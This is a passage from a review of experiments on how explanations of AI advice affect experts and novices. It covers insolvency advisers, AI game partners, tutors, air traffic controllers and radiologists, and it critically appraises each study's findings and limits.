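Users could read feedforward explanations while entering information, and feedback explanations after the system had made its recommendation. The feedforward explanations described in general terms how the different pieces of information related to one another, and the feedback explanations gave the reasons for the recommendation. Suppose a user is entering figures for a struggling furniture maker. A feedforward explanation might describe why overdue tax matters more when cash is short. If the system then recommends closing the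 company, the feedback explanation might be that the company has overdue tax and has lost a contract.

Explanations also differed in content. Some gave declarative knowledge, such as the definition of a term, and others gave procedural knowledge, meaning how to use facts to reach a decision.

Novices opened more feedforward explanations and definitions, while experts opened more feedback and procedural explanations. *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) summarises this pattern as novices looking for how to do the task and experts looking for why the system had suggested a course of action. This makes sense because an experienced partner doesn't need a definition of a secured creditor, but can't know how the program assessed a particular company without reading its explanation.

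People were also more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available. The more feedback explanations experts used, the closer their judgments came to the recommendation.

This may be because experts want to check advice before they accept it. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, found that experts working in their own field were more critical than novices and less likely to be persuaded by an advisory system. Perhaps a critical reader examines the reasons behind a recommendation and accepts it if they are sound. But the experts in the insolvency experiment chose how many explanations to open. Those already inclined to agree may have read more of them, so the link between reading and agreeing doesn't prove that reading the explanations led experts to agree.

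The experiment does not pass the crossover test. Each group favoured explanations that the other used less, but this shows only what they preferred. The reported effect on judgments was greater agreement with the system, which does not necessarily mean better decisions.

### Help now or skill later

*Insolvency & Intelligent Systems Research*, a University of Melbourne summary of the programme, reports that the programme's experiments did not support the expectation that novices could perform like experts by using a good system.

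A system that improves novices' work may also keep them from learning to do it themselves. Arnold and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices who learned with a knowledge management system did better than others while they had it, but significantly worse once the researchers removed it. The best explanation for a beginner could therefore depend on whether the aim is to improve the current decision or to build long-term skill.

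Arnold and colleagues tried to serve both aims. They trained 67 novice accountants for three days on six reconstructed insolvency cases of increasing difficulty. As the trainees gained experience, the explanations moved from definitions to rules and examples, and then to instruction in how to proceed. For some trainees the explanations appeared automatically, while others had to ask for them. The researchers also varied the screen layout, which for some trainees matched how experts organise their knowledge of the subject.

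Automatic explanations and the expert layout each led trainees to organise the subject more like experts. This result is encouraging but is weak evidence for tailoring, because the researchers compared automatic explanations with voluntary ones rather than matched explanations with unmatched ones, and no experts took part. The trainees might have learned just as much from automatic explanations that stayed at one level.

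### Building a house with an AI partner

People using the programs discussed so far could take their time over an explanation, but in a fast-moving task, reading more obviously delays the work. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* using Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and build things. Each player worked with an AI partner to build a four-level house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The partner could collect wood and stone and make some items, which it left in a shared chest, but only the human could build.

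The partner used two small decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions. One estimated what the human was doing, and the other chose the partner's next action. The researchers designed the trees by hand and adjusted them in a pilot study so that the partner would be very cooperative.

They tried two styles of explanation. One was a status line that gave the partner's current action in a few words, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The other showed the whole decision tree with the active branch highlighted, so the player could see what the partner was doing and what would make it do something else.

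In a first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games that paused every two minutes for questions. Both styles helped them understand how the partner made decisions, but the tree helped more. Only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what the partner would do next.

The second experiment measured building speed. Its 30 players were aged 18 to 23 and had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each built the house alone, then built it three more times with what they believed were three different partners. All three were the same program, which gave no explanation in one round, showed the status line in another and showed the tree in another, in random order. The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

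Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with no explanation, and also faster than with the tree. The tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They also did worse when the display included the partner's estimate of what the expert was doing than when it covered only the partner's own actions.

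Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to passing the crossover test. Everyone did the same task under every condition, and the study measured performance rather than opinion. The best policy also differed between the groups, with a status line for novices and no explanation for experts. But the comparison for experts combined the two styles, so it doesn't establish that the status line alone slowed them down. The crossover is also between some explanation and none, and there is no evidence that experts would have done better with a different style.

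The groups were small, and the researchers divided participants into novices and experts only after seeing their solo building times. The explanations couldn't have affected who counted as an expert, because the solo build came first, but a new experiment should still set the dividing line in advance.

Players' opinions would have misled a designer about whether the explanations helped. With novices and experts combined, players rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the partner with no explanation. But the tree did not make novices faster, and explanations slowed experts down.

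### Spoken explanations in a kitchen game

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) asked whether results like these would hold for a partner that had learned its behaviour through training. They used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by making and serving soup. Their AI partner had a manager layer that chose among 12 small jobs, such as picking up an onion, and a worker layer that made the individual movements. The explanations came directly from the manager's choices, in short sentences that began with phrases like "Now I'll".

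The researchers randomly assigned 38 people to get these explanations as text (14 people), as speech (10) or not at all (14). Each played four rounds of 80 seconds. Players without explanations averaged 125 points, and players with them 114. The gap was not statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 14% of the time. Players with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6, but this difference wasn't significant either. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect only large effects, so it leaves open whether explanations helped, hurt or did nothing.

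Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that expertise may affect how useful explanations are. The lower scores are consistent with this, since the Minecraft experts' scores were lower too. But nearly all the players were experienced gamers, with an average self-rating of 8.1 out of 10 for familiarity with video games. The experiment had no group of novices, so it could not have detected a crossover.

One result was statistically clear. Players who heard the explanations rated their bond with the partner at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha think this is because the manager updated its choice at every step of the game. The partner would announce one job and then do another. The announcement was accurate when the partner made it, but people took it as a promise. Players couldn't overlook the voice, whereas several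 overlooked the text at the bottom of the screen for most of the experiment.

So the better ratings in Minecraft may not carry over to other systems. An explanation of a partner's current choice helps with planning only if the partner sticks to that choice long enough.

### When guidance gets in the way

Research on teaching suggests why explanations might help novices and hinder experts. In the expertise reversal effect, instruction that works well for beginners can stop working, or even do harm, as they become more skilled. He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, summarise the usual explanation, which concerns the limit on how much information people can process at once.

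Suppose a teacher gives a class the full worked solution to a pair of equations. It helps a pupil who has never seen such a problem, because she doesn't have to search for each step while trying to remember the numbers. A pupil who has solved fifty of them already has a method and gains nothing from the solution. But if it is in front of her, she will probably read it and try to fit it to her own method, which takes attention away from the problem.

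Researchers have found the effect in experiments with human learners, including one on coordinate geometry. He-Yueya and colleagues reproduced it by using the language model GPT-3.5 to predict the test scores of 120 invented students. Their result adds little evidence about people, because the model's training data may well have included descriptions of the effect.

The same account could explain the Minecraft results. Experts could probably guess what a cooperative partner would do, so they spent time reading explanations and learned little from them. Novices had more to gain from a status line, but the tree may have contained more than they could take in during a game. Paleja and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but they found no significant difference in how demanding players said the work felt with and without explanations. Fernandes and Sardinha also found no significant difference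 in perceived demand between text and speech. Players may not notice a small loss of attention, or something else may have slowed the experts down.

Experiments on teaching usually test what pupils can do after the lesson, without the guidance, whereas the Minecraft experiment measured speed while the explanation was on the screen. An explanation could slow an expert down during the task and still teach her something useful about the system.

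The effect also applies only to information the reader already has. Insolvency experts had little use for definitions but did read the reasons for the system's recommendation, which were new to them. Experts therefore need less explanation of the work, but they may need as much explanation as anyone of what the system did, if they have time to read it.

### Tutors who went their own way

*AI Knows Best?* tested explanation styles on 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public recruited online. They judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning sincere, specific and directed at effort rather than talent. Both groups first studied guidelines and examples, then judged 20 responses under each of five conditions. The AI's advice came from GPT-4 and was right 80% of the time.

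The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Condition | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| AI's answer only | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| Answer with written reasoning | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| Answer with key words highlighted | 70.7 | 76.2 |
| Answer with both | 72.9 | 76.8 |

Neither style of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. Tutors did slightly better with written reasoning than with highlighting, and non-tutors did the reverse, but these gaps were less than half a judgment out of 20 and could easily be due to chance. Both groups scored highest with the two styles together. The results in the table are no good reason to treat tutors and non-tutors differently.

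Explanations did slow people down, from about six or seven seconds per judgment with the AI's answer alone to between 10 and 13 seconds with any kind of explanation.

Written reasoning also made tutors more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, tutors made mistakes 20.6% of the time with its answer alone and 15.6% with written reasoning. When it was wrong, they made mistakes 66.0% of the time with the answer alone and 75.0% with written reasoning. In a set of 20 judgments, with the AI right on 16, written reasoning would lead to 0.8 fewer mistakes when the AI was right and about 0.4 more when it was wrong.

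The small net gain depends on the AI being right so often. If tutors had responded the same way to a less accurate system, written reasoning would have done more harm than good once accuracy fell below about 64%. A designer who tested the explanation only on an accurate system would not discover this.

Tutors were more independent of the AI than non-tutors. Averaged over all five conditions, they made more mistakes on items the AI got right (19.5% versus 13.1%) and fewer on items it got wrong (66.0% versus 74.4%). Because the AI was more accurate than either group, this independence lowered the tutors' overall scores, though it would have helped if the AI had usually been wrong.

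The tutors may not have been experts at this task, so their results don't clearly show that experts trust themselves too much. Without AI they scored slightly lower than the non-tutors, although the difference was not significant, and their average age was only 22. They had training in the domain but no measurable advantage at judging praise, so their results are weak evidence of how explanations affect people who are better at the decision. The Minecraft researchers avoided this problem by timing each player's solo build instead of relying on a job title.

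## Air traffic control: advice that matches the controller's own habits

Tutors and Minecraft players saw different explanations, but the AI's advice or behaviour stayed the same. In air traffic control, researchers have also changed the advice, to test whether controllers would more readily accept a solution that resembled their own. *Solution space path planning* (2026), which presents a new route-planning method for controllers, reports that researchers have developed many such tools, but only a few have reached real operations because controllers did not readily accept them.

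### Two aircraft and many ways to separate them

An en-route controller manages aircraft cruising at high altitude through a block of airspace called a sector. Any two aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two are going to come closer than that, the controller must resolve the conflict, usually by telling a pilot to change heading or altitude, and occasionally speed.

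Suppose one aircraft is flying north and another is flying east, at the same altitude and towards the same point. The controller has several safe ways to keep them apart. She could turn the eastbound aircraft right to pass behind the northbound one, turn the northbound aircraft left to pass behind the eastbound one, or turn both slightly and share the delay between them. She also has to choose when to act and how much room to leave. Six miles and ten miles are both safe, but ten leaves more room for error and requires a longer detour.

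Controllers differ in how they resolve conflicts between aircraft. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers, some of which found that controllers mostly change headings and others that they mostly change altitudes. The choice can depend on the geometry of the conflict, the limits of the sector, and a wish to give airlines a direct route. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) cites earlier research suggesting that it may also depend on who trained the controller.

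A program that looks only for the most efficient route may choose one that no controller would. Controllers expect tidy headings and standard traffic flows, and these preferences are hard to write into a formula. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) warns that optimised routes can look "erratic or robotic" to controllers and be awkward to describe to pilots by radio.

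### Changing the solution or changing the explanation

Conformance is how closely a system's proposed solution matches the one the user would have chosen. Transparency, in this research, is how much a system shows the user about how it works, and adding an explanation is one way to increase it.

A designer can change the explanation without changing the recommended solution, or change the solution without changing the explanation. Suppose a system recommends turning the eastbound aircraft 20 degrees to the right. The designer could add a line of text saying that this will keep the two aircraft ten miles apart, which tells the controller more but leaves the recommended turn the same. The designer could instead fit the solution to the controller by having the system recommend the smaller turn she usually makes. If she accepts it, the aircraft will fly a different route. Fitting the solution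 can therefore make the traffic more or less safe and efficient, even if the controller learns nothing about the system.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, combine the two ideas in a grid. "Perfect AI" does the right thing for reasons the controller understands, while "Confusing AI" does the right thing but she doesn't understand why. "Peculiar AI" does something strange for reasons she understands, and "Stupid AI" does something strange that she doesn't understand. These labels treat a solution that matches the controller's own as the right one, which is convenient for studying acceptance but ignores the possibility that the system has found a better one.

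### Replays that the controllers did not recognise

The European project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice from automation that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No existing program could guarantee such a match, so the researchers secretly replayed the controllers' own solutions as the automation's advice. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment in full.

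Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Each two-minute scene contained other traffic and one planned conflict, which the controllers could resolve by changing headings or speeds. The researchers reused each scene several times, rotating the map and renaming the exit points so that nobody would recognise it.

The controllers returned about three weeks later to work with what they believed was an automated adviser. It suggested a solution to each planned conflict, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions. The other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict differently, for example by moving the other aircraft.

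Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also rated their agreement with their own solutions higher and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. They said afterwards they had not recognised the replays. This is good evidence that conformance increases acceptance, because the same people saw both kinds of advice on the same display.

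The colleagues' solutions were workable too, so controllers' higher acceptance of advice that matched their own habits is not evidence of better decisions. Acceptance also rose from 57.0% in light traffic to 74.6% in heavy traffic, about as much as it rose with conformance. Westin suspects that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate can partly reflect a lack of time to look for problems.

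### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. They may have been biased against automation, or they might not have solved the same conflict the same way twice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated both possibilities with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine still in training.

To test for bias, researchers told the experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so acceptance varied too little to show whether the stated source mattered. Some admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with, which is another reason to be careful about treating acceptance as approval.

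To test consistency, the researchers had all 14 participants solve the same right-angle conflict four times. Seven always redirected an aircraft to pass behind the other, and four always redirected it to pass in front, so eleven were consistent in this respect. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin's thesis similarly reports that, across several experiments, controllers were consistent in their broad strategy but not in details such as the exact heading.

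This makes it plausible that many of the rejected replays were solutions the controllers no longer preferred. An expert who takes the first workable action that comes to mind, as Klein's fire commanders usually did, has no reason to take the same one every time. A system that copied a controller's exact headings could therefore mistake accidental details for preferences.

The nine trainees also tried two displays of the headings and speeds available to an aircraft. The plainer one showed only the options at the aircraft's current speed, while the richer one showed the options at every speed. They said the richer display made it easier to understand why the system had suggested a solution, but they accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 77.8% of suggestions based on their own solutions and 66.7% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant in such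 a small group.

The richer display may also have changed which solutions some trainees preferred. They tended to use speed changes more often with it, although three people accounted for most of the increase. The researchers had recorded the trainees' own solutions on the plainer display, so those solutions may not have matched what the trainees would have done with the richer one.

### The MAHALO experiment

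A later European project, MAHALO, varied conformance and transparency together, using machine learning to produce some of the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Two controllers' data were faulty, leaving 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of more than 16.

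Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, meeting six different conflicts six times each. The researchers then prepared three sources of advice:

- **Personal models** aimed to reproduce each controller's own solutions. The team had hoped to train a neural network for each person but had too little data, so they looked for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and built the advice from those.
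- **A group model** learned from the pooled solutions of many controllers, with 720 examples for the Italian simulation and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
- **An optimised model** used no data from controllers. It learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart without taking them far off their routes.

They also prepared three displays. The plainest showed a line in the recommended direction. The second added a diagram around the aircraft to show the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third added a text explanation, which included the distance the system was trying to keep between the two aircraft.

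Four to six weeks after the first session, the controllers returned and saw every combination of model and display for two of the original conflicts, in which the aircraft converged at 68 degrees (A) and 134 degrees (B). They could accept the recommended turn, adjust it, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice. The simulation then paused while the controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how well they understood it, and how similar it was to what they would have done.

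### Different winners in Italy and Sweden

The best-liked model varied by site and conflict. The table shows the significant differences in agreement ratings and the optimised model's target separation.

| Site and conflict | Optimised model's target (nautical miles) | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 | No significant overall difference | No significant overall difference |
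| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Personal and group | Optimised |

In the Italian study, controllers preferred the optimised advice for conflict A to advice based on their own solutions, which seems to contradict MUFASA. But they also rated the optimised advice as more similar to what they would have done. The personal models apparently failed to capture how these controllers would solve that conflict, so the result is weak evidence of how controllers respond to advice that does match their own habits.

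The Swedish ratings fit this reading. For both conflicts, controllers agreed more with the advice they considered more similar to their own solutions. Perceived conformance therefore predicted agreement better than the names of the models did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because controllers gave both ratings in the same pause and may have rated any solution they liked as similar to their own.

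Each personal model had only six solutions to learn from for a given conflict. A few controllers solved it almost the same way every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, or how much room they left. Six examples are too few to show whether a controller who varies like this has a complicated habit or none.

The optimised models also differed greatly between the sites. In Italy, the model advised a small turn about 20 seconds into the scene and left a fairly tight margin. In Sweden, it waited more than 90 seconds and left a margin of over ten miles. The contrast between the two countries may therefore reflect differences between the models as much as between the controllers.

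### More detail did not increase agreement

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice when the display explained more. Averaged over the three models, the amount of detail had no significant effect on any measure, and controllers tended to respond worse with more detail.

The researchers think this happened because detail made a mismatch easier to see. If the text gives the system's target distance as 10.5 miles, a controller who normally leaves seven knows at once that the turn is larger than she would have made. She couldn't tell that from a line pointing to the right, which doesn't show how much room the turn will leave.

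The researchers split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual margin was to the optimised model's target. As the explanations became more detailed, responses in the closer half stayed the same or became more positive, while those in the farther half generally became more negative. With the text explanation on conflict B in Italy, the typical controller in the closer half kept the system's margin exactly, while the typical controller in the farther half changed it by 2.57 miles.

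The evidence that controllers respond better to margins near their own is fairly good. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of site and conflict allow 84 comparisons between the halves. Chance alone would make about four of them significant, but eleven were, and ten of those favoured the closer half.

There is less evidence that detail widened the gap. The researchers compared the halves separately on each display and did not report a direct test of whether the difference between them grew with more detail. Each half had only nine people in Italy and seven in Sweden, and the researchers split them after noticing that usual margins fell into two clusters. For conflict B in Italy, the halves were hardly distinct, since everyone in one was within 1.0 mile of the target and everyone in the other was more than 1.1 miles away.

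One comparison resembles a crossover. On conflict A in Italy, the farther half agreed more with the optimised advice when they saw only the line, while the closer half agreed more when they saw the text. The closer half's difference was not significant, and neither result measures the quality of decisions.

### When an explanation should lower acceptance

The project's final report, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, describes a hypothetical system that gives poor advice. A good explanation would help controllers recognise the poor advice and accept less of it, while an explanation that made them accept more would be dangerous. Designers who judge explanations by acceptance rates could therefore choose the ones that best hide the system's faults.

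This argument is sound, but MAHALO doesn't show that the controllers in the farther half were right to object. The optimised model's targets were all above the five-mile minimum, and the researchers had no independent standard for the best margin. A controller who reduced the separation from ten miles to seven may have spared a flight an unnecessary detour, or may have preferred a familiar solution. Researchers could test this by including some advice clearly worse than the controller's own solution and some clearly better, then counting how often controllers told them apart.

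In a more recent British study, experts used an explanation to find a specific fault. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching two AI agents manage simulated traffic. The display marked which other aircraft each agent considered when directing a flight.

One agent, Hawk, marked a faster aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with a slower one. The controllers noticed that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". At that speed, it would take 25 minutes to close a five-nautical-mile gap. They could see that Hawk was being too cautious and which cue it had misjudged. Simkute recommends this kind of display for experts.

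The explanation did not make the controllers trust the agents. The controllers became more negative when they saw an agent repeat a mistake, and they could distrust safe, understandable behaviour if it fell below their professional standards. These findings are preliminary and come from comments, so they can't show how often the controllers' criticisms were correct. But a controller who can say what the agent got wrong has a better reason for rejecting its advice than one who only knows she would have acted differently.

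### How much a busy controller wants to read

Detail also takes time to read. In another European project, ARTIMATION, controllers saw solutions to simulated conflicts on three displays. The plainest, called a "black box" in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024), showed only the proposed routes and instructions. A heat map added the safe and dangerous areas the program had explored, and a storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with alternatives.

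The extra detail in the heat map and storyboard made solutions harder to understand without making the program's reasons for them seem any clearer. For easy conflicts, the average rating for ease of understanding the solution was 4.56 out of 5 with the plain display, 3.67 with the heat map and 3.56 with the storyboard. Ratings for understanding why the program had proposed it were almost identical, at 4.33, 4.33 and 4.22. The pattern was the same for hard conflicts.

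According to Zou and Borst's *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (2026), controllers in that project preferred the plain display because of time pressure. They thought explanations would be more useful in training and should stay hidden during live work until someone asked for them. Zou and Borst also surveyed controllers and drone experts about a future system for managing drone traffic. In normal operation, respondents generally preferred information about the traffic and the system's plans to information about how its algorithm worked, but they considered transparency especially important when the automation failed.

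These preferences fit Simkute's sparse screen and share its weakness, since a controller who hasn't noticed a failure may not ask for the explanation.

### How far advice should conform

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that MAHALO's results favour highly personalised advice with little explanation. They argue that a system doing the right thing doesn't need to be transparent. But in these experiments "the right thing" mostly means what the controller would have done anyway. If she has a bad habit, a system that copies her will seem to confirm it, and she will have little reason to look for an explanation. Westin warns that conformance can increase trust whether or not a system is reliable.

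Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that systems do more than imitate controllers. They want a system to look for the best solution, adjust it to the individual controller where that is reasonable, and explain why it is better when it goes against her preferences. MAHALO did not test that kind of explanation. Its text gave controllers the system's target margin but did not compare the advantages of that margin with those of their own.

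Conformance can also make handovers between controllers harder. A controller taking over a sector has to understand what the previous one was doing, which is easier if everyone works in a similar way. Personalised advice can narrow a controller's choices too, if the system can recommend only some of them. MAHALO's advice always turned a single aircraft, which didn't suit controllers who would have turned both slightly.

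Collecting enough data is another obstacle. According to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflict scenarios to model just two controllers, and the models could predict only heading changes. One controller was very consistent and accepted the other's solutions only when they looked identical to her own. The other had less radar experience and was more open to alternatives. Guleria and colleagues wondered whether conformance matters only once a controller has settled habits. Two controllers are too few to tell, and the MUFASA controllers responded clearly to conformance despite having only two and a half years' experience on average.

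A compromise between the controller's style and efficiency may be enough. In a separate experiment that the survey describes, controllers liked advice in their own style best, closely followed by advice that balanced their style against travel time. The most efficient advice was less popular. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest starting with advice that closely matches the controller's habits and moving gradually towards better solutions as she comes to trust the system. By then, however, she may be used to accepting its suggestions without much checking, so the system would need to make clear when and why its advice starts to differ from what she would do.

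## Reading medical images: radiologists and other physicians

The air traffic control experiments mostly compared controllers with one another, so they can't show whether specialists and non-specialists need different explanations. Medical imaging makes that comparison easier. Radiologists train for years to interpret X-rays and scans, but other physicians often have to interpret them too. For example, an emergency physician on a night shift may have to read a chest X-ray because no radiologist is on duty. Researchers can show her and a radiologist the same image with the same AI advice and check whether the same explanation helps both.

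The first experiments of this kind, published between 2021 and 2024, used chest X-rays and mostly simulated the AI with advice written by human experts. They provide little evidence about how good AI is now, and they predate physicians' use of language models that can produce fluent arguments for a diagnosis. But the researchers controlled exactly what each physician saw, which is harder with a real system.

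### Radiologists followed wrong advice too

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients. Each case came with a chest X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Every participant received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. The researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

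Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often when the advice was correct than when it was wrong. For the other physicians, the gap was about 38 points. Nobody worked without advice, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. Still, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Only 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians were right both times.

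Whether the advice was right or wrong made an especially large difference in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. Readers often miss abnormalities in these places, and someone who doesn't think to look there has no reason to doubt an AI that reports none.

Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the other physicians did not. Labelling the advice as AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. A hospital that asked its radiologists about the system would therefore have heard more scepticism than was evident in their diagnoses.

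### Arrows on the X-ray

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) used the same X-rays to test whether an explanation would help. This time the participants were 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency physicians, and all the advice was correct. On half of each participant's cases, arrows marked the area that had led to the diagnosis. A senior radiologist had placed the arrows, so they were about as accurate as such marks can be.

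The researchers left two of the eight cases out of the analysis because they had no arrows. On the other six, arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first gain was statistically significant.

The results do not show that arrows help only non-specialists. The two groups' gains differ by just 2.25 points, and by a calculation from the reported p-values, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. Radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably as well.

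Both groups did somewhat better with arrows, so a hospital with this system should show them to everyone. There is only weak evidence that non-specialists gained more.

Because the AI's advice was always right in this experiment, the researchers also counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the AI. A physician who accepted every suggestion without opening the X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see the abnormality or just made them more willing to agree, and these effects can't be distinguished without cases where the AI is wrong.

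### A box around the problem or a similar image

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues. They gave eight chest X-rays to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each X-ray, and about three-quarters of the suggestions were correct.

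Some physicians saw local explanations, which drew a box around the part of the X-ray that mattered most, such as the cloudy patch in a case of suspected pneumonia. Others saw global explanations, which compared the patient's X-ray with another X-ray showing the suggested diagnosis.

The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| AI advice | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
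| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was very low with either explanation, and the small difference between them was not significant. Taken at face value, these figures favour boxes for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But physicians also decided faster with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests that some of the benefit came from agreeing with the AI more readily rather than inspecting the image more closely.

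The effect of expertise depended on the AI's reported confidence. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes only at high confidence (80–94%), and radiologists only at low confidence (65–79%). Neither group did significantly better with the comparison image at either level, so the advantage did not switch from one style to the other. The confidence result is hard to interpret because the researchers made the explanations less precise when confidence was low, with looser boxes and less typical comparison images. Radiologists may have been reacting to a poor comparison image rather than to the reported confidence.

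### Written explanations, heat maps or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested written explanations in *Fool Me Once?* (2024). They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays, most of whom were not radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's suggestion, 20 with an added heat map, 20 with an added written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions and explanations came from a real model, and the researchers chose cases so that its suggestions were right 70% of the time.

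The model had learned to write its explanations from radiologists' reports. A typical explanation described where an abnormality was, how severe it looked and what else might explain it. Physicians who order an X-ray normally receive the findings in a similar form, so the text fitted their usual work better than a heat map did.

Participants ranked text explanations highest on average and heat maps lowest. They thought the model with heat maps was about 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. But when the AI was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

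Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can be largely accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, it might correctly describe a shadow in the lower left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. People who read such text explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong diagnosis than with no explanation.

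Text and heat maps together worked best when correct diagnoses came with good explanations and wrong diagnoses came with poor ones. In those cases, people who saw both were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw neither, but a designer can't ensure that an AI's explanations are poor whenever its diagnoses are wrong.

The experiment had too few radiologists to show whether the text would have influenced specialists less. It did show that readers can like a familiar form of explanation even when it makes them worse at catching errors.

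### Three ways for GPT-4 to explain a diagnosis

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations in a study of 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles.

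The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an early-2024 version that was already old when the experiment ran in late 2025, in one of three formats:

- **Diagnosis only** (24 radiologists) gave a single diagnosis with little or no justification, in about 63 words.
- **Differential diagnosis** (30 radiologists) listed the five likeliest diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each, in about 209 words.
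- **Step-by-step reasoning** (23 radiologists) gave one diagnosis and explained how the patient's history and images led to it, in about 189 words.

Physicians routinely draw up a differential diagnosis to avoid settling on the first idea and overlooking another disease that would explain the same findings. The list was therefore the closest of the three formats to ordinary clinical practice. It should have done well if explanations work best when they resemble how people already think in their jobs.

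Radiologists who saw the list were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.446). Those who saw only a diagnosis gained 5.0 points, which was not significant either (p = 0.150). Those who saw step-by-step reasoning gained 12.2 points (p = 0.001), 9.7 more than with the list and 7.2 more than with the diagnosis alone. All three groups found GPT-4's help about equally useful, so asking them would not have revealed which format improved accuracy most.

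### The formats did not give the same advice

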